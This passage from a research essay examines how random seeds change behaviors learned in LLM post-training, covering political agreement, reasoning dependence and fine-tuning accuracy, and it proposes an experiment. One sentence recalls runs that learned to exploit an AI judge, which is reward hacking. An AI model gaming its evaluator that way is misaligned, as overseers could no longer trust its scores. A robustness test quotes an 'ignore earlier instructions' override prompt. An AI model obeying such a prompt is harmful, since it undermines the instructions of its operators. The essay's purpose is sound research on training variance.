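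Zheng and colleagues also averaged the weights of a leniently trained model and a strictly trained one in different proportions. The types of failure shifted smoothly from one model's pattern to the other's, and the solve rate hardly changed. If each run had settled into a separate stable solution, the averages would probably have performed worse. But the two models had started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, which may have kept them close together.

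### Political answers under three seeds

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured how political opinions varied between seeds. They took 200 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys on which most Democrats and most Republicans chose answers on opposite sides of the scale. They wrote 25 rewordings of each of 100 questions for training and held back the other 100. They built eleven training sets, whose shares of Democratic answers ranged from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps.

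Three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, went through five training paths: supervised fine-tuning alone, or supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, GRPO, DPO then GRPO, or GRPO then DPO. GRPO used eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. The main measure, the *agreement score*, is the share of answers that match the Democratic majority among those that match either party's majority. A score of 0.5 means that the model's answers match each party equally often.

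Liu and colleagues ran every path with three seeds. For each of the eleven training sets, they computed the standard deviation of the agreement score across seeds on the 100 questions covered in training, and then took the root mean square of the eleven results:

| Training path | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Then DPO | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
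| Then GRPO | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Then DPO, then GRPO | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| Then GRPO, then DPO | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.076 |

Agreement varied between runs about three times as much after GRPO as after DPO on Qwen, and about five times as much on OLMo. On Llama, it varied almost equally after either method. Training with GRPO and then DPO gave the least variation of any training path on Qwen but the most on OLMo, so DPO doesn't reliably make runs more alike.

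With every seed, a training set that favored one party generally produced a model that favored it even more strongly. The average increase was about 0.12 on the agreement scale. The composition of the data had a much larger effect than the seed. After supervised fine-tuning alone, Llama's agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 depending on the training set.

That range partly reflects how far Liu and colleagues varied the data. Developers rarely choose between an entirely Democratic dataset and an entirely Republican one. If agreement changed one for one with the data, a standard deviation of 0.064 between seeds would match the effect of changing about 6% of the training answers. Two datasets that a developer considers equivalent could easily differ that much, so the seed could matter about as much as the choice between them.

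### Sources of the spread

Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO varied more between seeds than DPO on two models because, unlike DPO, it samples responses during training. Their experiment can't confirm this, because each new seed also changed the data order and the initial values of the LoRA matrices (the small added matrices that they trained). On Llama, supervised fine-tuning varied more between seeds than GRPO, even though it samples no responses.

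DPO also left the models very confident in their answers. The test records only the highest-scoring option, and a small random change in the weights is less likely to change a confident answer. Agreement could therefore vary less after DPO even if the weights varied just as much.

The variance of agreement after GRPO was 8 times the variance after DPO on Qwen, and 28 times on OLMo. Each method had eleven sets of three runs, but the sets were not independent, because for a given seed all eleven final stages started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. If the sets had been independent, chance would almost never produce ratios like these. In the worst case, the eleven sets contain only as much information as one, and chance would give ratios at least this far from 1 about 23% of the time on Qwen and 7% on OLMo.

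A spread in agreement also need not mean that runs acquired different political leanings. Suppose each seed settled every question separately, by a fair coin flip. The standard deviation of agreement over 100 questions would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

and biased coins would give less. The spread after DPO is well within this limit, so it could come entirely from unrelated changes on individual questions. The 0.064 after GRPO is slightly above it, which hints that some seeds moved many answers in the same direction.

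Even a shared shift might not be political. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, models trained on more Democratic answers usually came to agree less with Democrats. The models had apparently learned to prefer certain option numbers as well as certain opinions. A seed could therefore change agreement by making a model favor higher option numbers.

This setup is closer to preference fine-tuning than training on mathematics is, because the data contained opinions instead of correct answers. But the responses were single option numbers, and the training did not use a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Training on longer responses scored by a reward model could produce more variation between seeds, because the gradients tend to be noisier, or less variation, because a KL penalty would limit drift.

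### How an early preference persists

Liu and colleagues provide better evidence that political leanings persist than that they arise by chance. In another experiment, they gave eleven Llama checkpoints different political leanings through supervised fine-tuning and then trained each one further on every mixture of opinions. A second round of supervised fine-tuning could erase the first leaning. All eleven checkpoints reached equal agreement when the new data was between 40% and 60% Democratic.

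DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they started, and undoing an extreme leaning required training data with a clear majority of opposing answers. On training paths that included GRPO, some checkpoints couldn't return to equal agreement under any data mixture. One likely reason is that a policy with a strong preference chooses the same option in all eight responses in most groups. Such groups produce no update, even if the training set labels the other answer as correct.

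The first stage also left effects that the agreement score didn't reveal. Liu and colleagues tested how easily models changed their answers when a prompt told them to ignore earlier instructions and choose the opposing party's answer. The figures below are for models that ended up nearly neutral after two stages of training:

| Leaning after the first stage | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 58% |
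| Republican | 7% |
| Democratic | 5% |

Models with similar final scores could thus respond very differently to the same pressure, depending on their training history. The researchers created the early leaning deliberately. If chance produced an equally strong leaning, later DPO or GRPO might preserve it too, but the differences between seeds were far smaller than the leanings tested here.

### A behavior that changed sign

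In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found a behavior that changed direction between seeds. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 8B to follow a group conversation and decide at each point whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. The model reasoned in writing before each decision, and Mendi and Bent wanted to know how much the decision depended on that reasoning.

The *dependence gap* is the share of decisions that change when the model's reasoning is replaced with neutral filler of the same length, minus the share that change when the reasoning is cut to its first half. For the untrained model, these shares were 40.3% and 27.7%, a gap of 12.6 percentage points. A positive gap means that keeping the first half of the reasoning preserved more of the original decisions than filler did.

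One reward paid only for correct decisions. The other added a 30% bonus to a correct decision if it differed from the one the model made with its reasoning cut short. Mendi and Bent trained three models with each:

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 | 0.091 |
| With the bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 | 0.024 |

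Someone who trained only the second model with the plain reward would conclude that this reward makes reasoning counterproductive, while someone who trained only the third would conclude the opposite. Each of the six gaps is statistically significant when tested on individual decisions, but that test shows only that a particular trained model has the behavior, not that its reward caused it. Mendi and Bent therefore argue that the unit of comparison should be the training run, not the test item.

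### Separating training differences from measurement error

Two runs can appear to differ because the policies differ or because the test is imprecise. If the measurement errors are independent of the policies, the variances add:

$$\text{observed variance} = \text{variance between policies} + \text{variance of measurement}$$

Researchers can estimate the measurement part by testing one trained policy several times with fresh responses, or from the usual standard error over test items. In *Why2Speak*, the significance tests imply a standard error of about 0.02 for each dependence gap. For the plain reward, this leaves a standard deviation between policies of

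$$\sqrt{0.091^2 - 0.021^2} \approx 0.089$$

so nearly all of the variation came from training. With the bonus, the same calculation leaves only about 0.01, which three seeds can't distinguish from zero.

Adding test items reduces only measurement error. If policies from repeated runs differ with a standard deviation of 0.09, testing a single run on a million conversations would still leave an uncertainty of 0.09 about the typical effect of the reward.

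Two policies may also differ only on the particular questions asked. Repeating the test can't reveal this when every policy answers the same fixed questions with its most likely answer, as in the political study, because the scores are identical each time and the measurement error seems to be zero. Researchers can check by splitting the questions at random and asking whether the runs that lean one way on the first half also lean that way on the second, as they would if the leaning were general.

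### Whether unrewarded behavior varies more

The model of weakly rewarded traits predicts that runs will agree on what the reward strongly favors and differ on what it barely affects. The *Why2Speak* results seem to fit this prediction, because the dependence gap varied much less across seeds when the reward took account of the reasoning. But with only three seeds per reward, a difference in spread this large would appear about 13% of the time even if both rewards produced equal variation.

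Another limitation is that the bonus rewards decisions that change when the reasoning is cut in half, rather than directly rewarding a larger gap. Such changes make the gap smaller. The comparison therefore shows that one of two rewards gave more consistent results, but it isn't cleanly between a rewarded behavior and an unrewarded one.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found what looks like the opposite pattern. They fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model on worked solutions in Greek, using three seeds that changed only the data order and the initialization of the added matrices:

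| Seed | Accuracy | Answers without the requested final line | Reasoning in Greek | Typical length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 10% | 100% | 132 words |
| 43 | 68.7% | 41% | 100% | 148 words |
| 44 | 76.4% | 3% | 100% | 152 words |

Changing the seed in supervised fine-tuning moved accuracy by 7.7 points, more than any tested change to the data or the training recipe, while the language and length of the reasoning stayed about the same. The model that lost accuracy also often failed to end with the requested answer line. Because supervised fine-tuning uses no reward or sampled responses, this result shows that seeds can affect behavior considerably without policy-gradient noise.

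Relative to their means, reasoning length and accuracy varied by similar amounts between seeds, with standard deviations of 7% and 6%. Relative to the change that training produced, length varied much less. Fine-tuning cut the reasoning from about 1,010 words to 144, and the standard deviation between seeds was only 1% of that reduction. It lowered accuracy by an average of 3.4 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. The training data strongly favored short Greek reasoning but had little consistent effect on accuracy, so chance mattered more for accuracy.

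How much a behavior varies between runs therefore seems to depend on how strongly and consistently training encourages or discourages it, not just on whether it is rewarded. This pressure can come from the reward, the demonstrations, or a correlation with something else. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the reward did not score tool use directly, but training still reduced it when tools led to wrong answers. Even a rewarded score can vary a lot between runs if training barely improves it.

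### What three seeds can show

Three runs can show that a large effect repeats, but they give a poor estimate of how much results vary between runs. If results are roughly normal, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the observed value to more than six times it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos observed a standard deviation of 4.4 points, which gives an interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points.

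They also calculated how many seeds a fair comparison of two training methods would need. To detect a difference $\Delta$ at the 5% level with a 90% chance of success, each method needs about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. With $\sigma = 4.4$ points, a difference of 6.3 points takes 11 runs per method, and one of 3.2 points takes 40.

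The formula assumes that results scatter evenly around an average, but they may fall into distinct groups. The path-dependence essay treats this as a separate question from how much runs vary. Kirouane and Petrocheilos got two results near 76% and one at 68.7%, which could reflect ordinary scatter or an occasional failure. In the experiment where five of ten runs learned to exploit the same AI judge, an average would not have described any of the policies well.

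Three seeds can easily miss such groups:

| Share of runs with the unusual outcome | Chance that three runs include none | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 5 |
| 33% | 30% | 8 |
| 10% | 73% | 29 |

A developer who trains three policies and finds that they behave alike can rule out frequent large differences between runs, but not a behavior that only one run in ten would learn.

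### An experiment that would isolate sampling noise

To test whether gradient noise changes what a policy learns, researchers would need to vary only the random numbers used to sample tokens. Every run would use the same starting weights, initial values for any added matrices, reward model and prompt order. A few runs should also share the same random numbers, because rounding on parallel processors can differ slightly between runs and eventually change a sampled token. Variation among these runs would show how much of the total variation comes from hardware.

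The next step is to change the gradient's variance without changing its average, which is convenient to do by varying the group size. With the same prompts at each step, going from 4 to 16 responses per prompt cuts the variance from sampling responses to roughly a quarter and takes about four times the compute. RLOO suits this test because, unlike GRPO, it has the same average gradient at every group size.

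Researchers could also vary the gradient's variance by changing the baseline. Adding a fixed number to the RLOO baseline usually makes the gradient noisier without changing its average. They could add the number in some runs and subtract it in others, since Chung and colleagues found that the direction of the change can matter as well as the resulting variance. Combining two group sizes with three baselines (unchanged, raised and lowered) gives six settings.

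Clipping and repeated updates on old responses are common in training, but they add bias, so the experiment should make only one update per batch. It should also use plain gradient descent. Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW take smaller average steps when gradients are noisier, so with them a larger group would also act like a higher learning rate.

The measurements should cover the reward and a list of traits chosen before training, such as formality, use of lists, willingness to disagree with the user, and answers to opinion questions. Few traits are entirely unrewarded, because a reward model gives some score to every feature of a response, but researchers could use responses from the starting policy to estimate how strongly each trait correlates with the reward. If sampling noise matters, traits with weak correlations should vary more between runs, and this variation should shrink as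 group size increases. Cutting gradient variance to a quarter should roughly halve the standard deviation of a trait that only drifts randomly. If the data and reward mostly determine the final traits, group size should make little difference to them.

Three runs per setting would be far too few to show that one setting has more variance than another. At the 5% level, the observed variance ratio would have to be at least 19. With 16 runs per setting, a ratio of 2.4 is enough, and the test would detect a true ratio of 4 about 80% of the time. Six settings with 16 runs each make 96 runs, which is realistic only with small models or short training.

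A branching version would test whether early chance matters most. Researchers could train eight policies for 50 updates with different sampled responses, then continue training four copies of each with new random numbers. If the four copies of a policy end up alike but differ from those of the other seven, the early samples shaped the result. If they differ from each other as much as unrelated runs do, later chance erased the effect of the early samples.

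Existing experiments contain parts of this design. Lochab and colleagues started from an exact tie and let different samples break it, but in a policy with only 20 possible outputs. Mao and colleagues held the responses and random rewards fixed and changed the starting model. Hu and colleagues fixed the questions and their order but varied the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues' political study could come closest with the modest change of rerunning only the GRPO stage from a single fine-tuned checkpoint, with the data order and initialization fixed. The remaining spread would come from sampling, apart from any hardware effects. Comparing it with the original 0.064 on Qwen and OLMo would show how much of that figure sampling explains.
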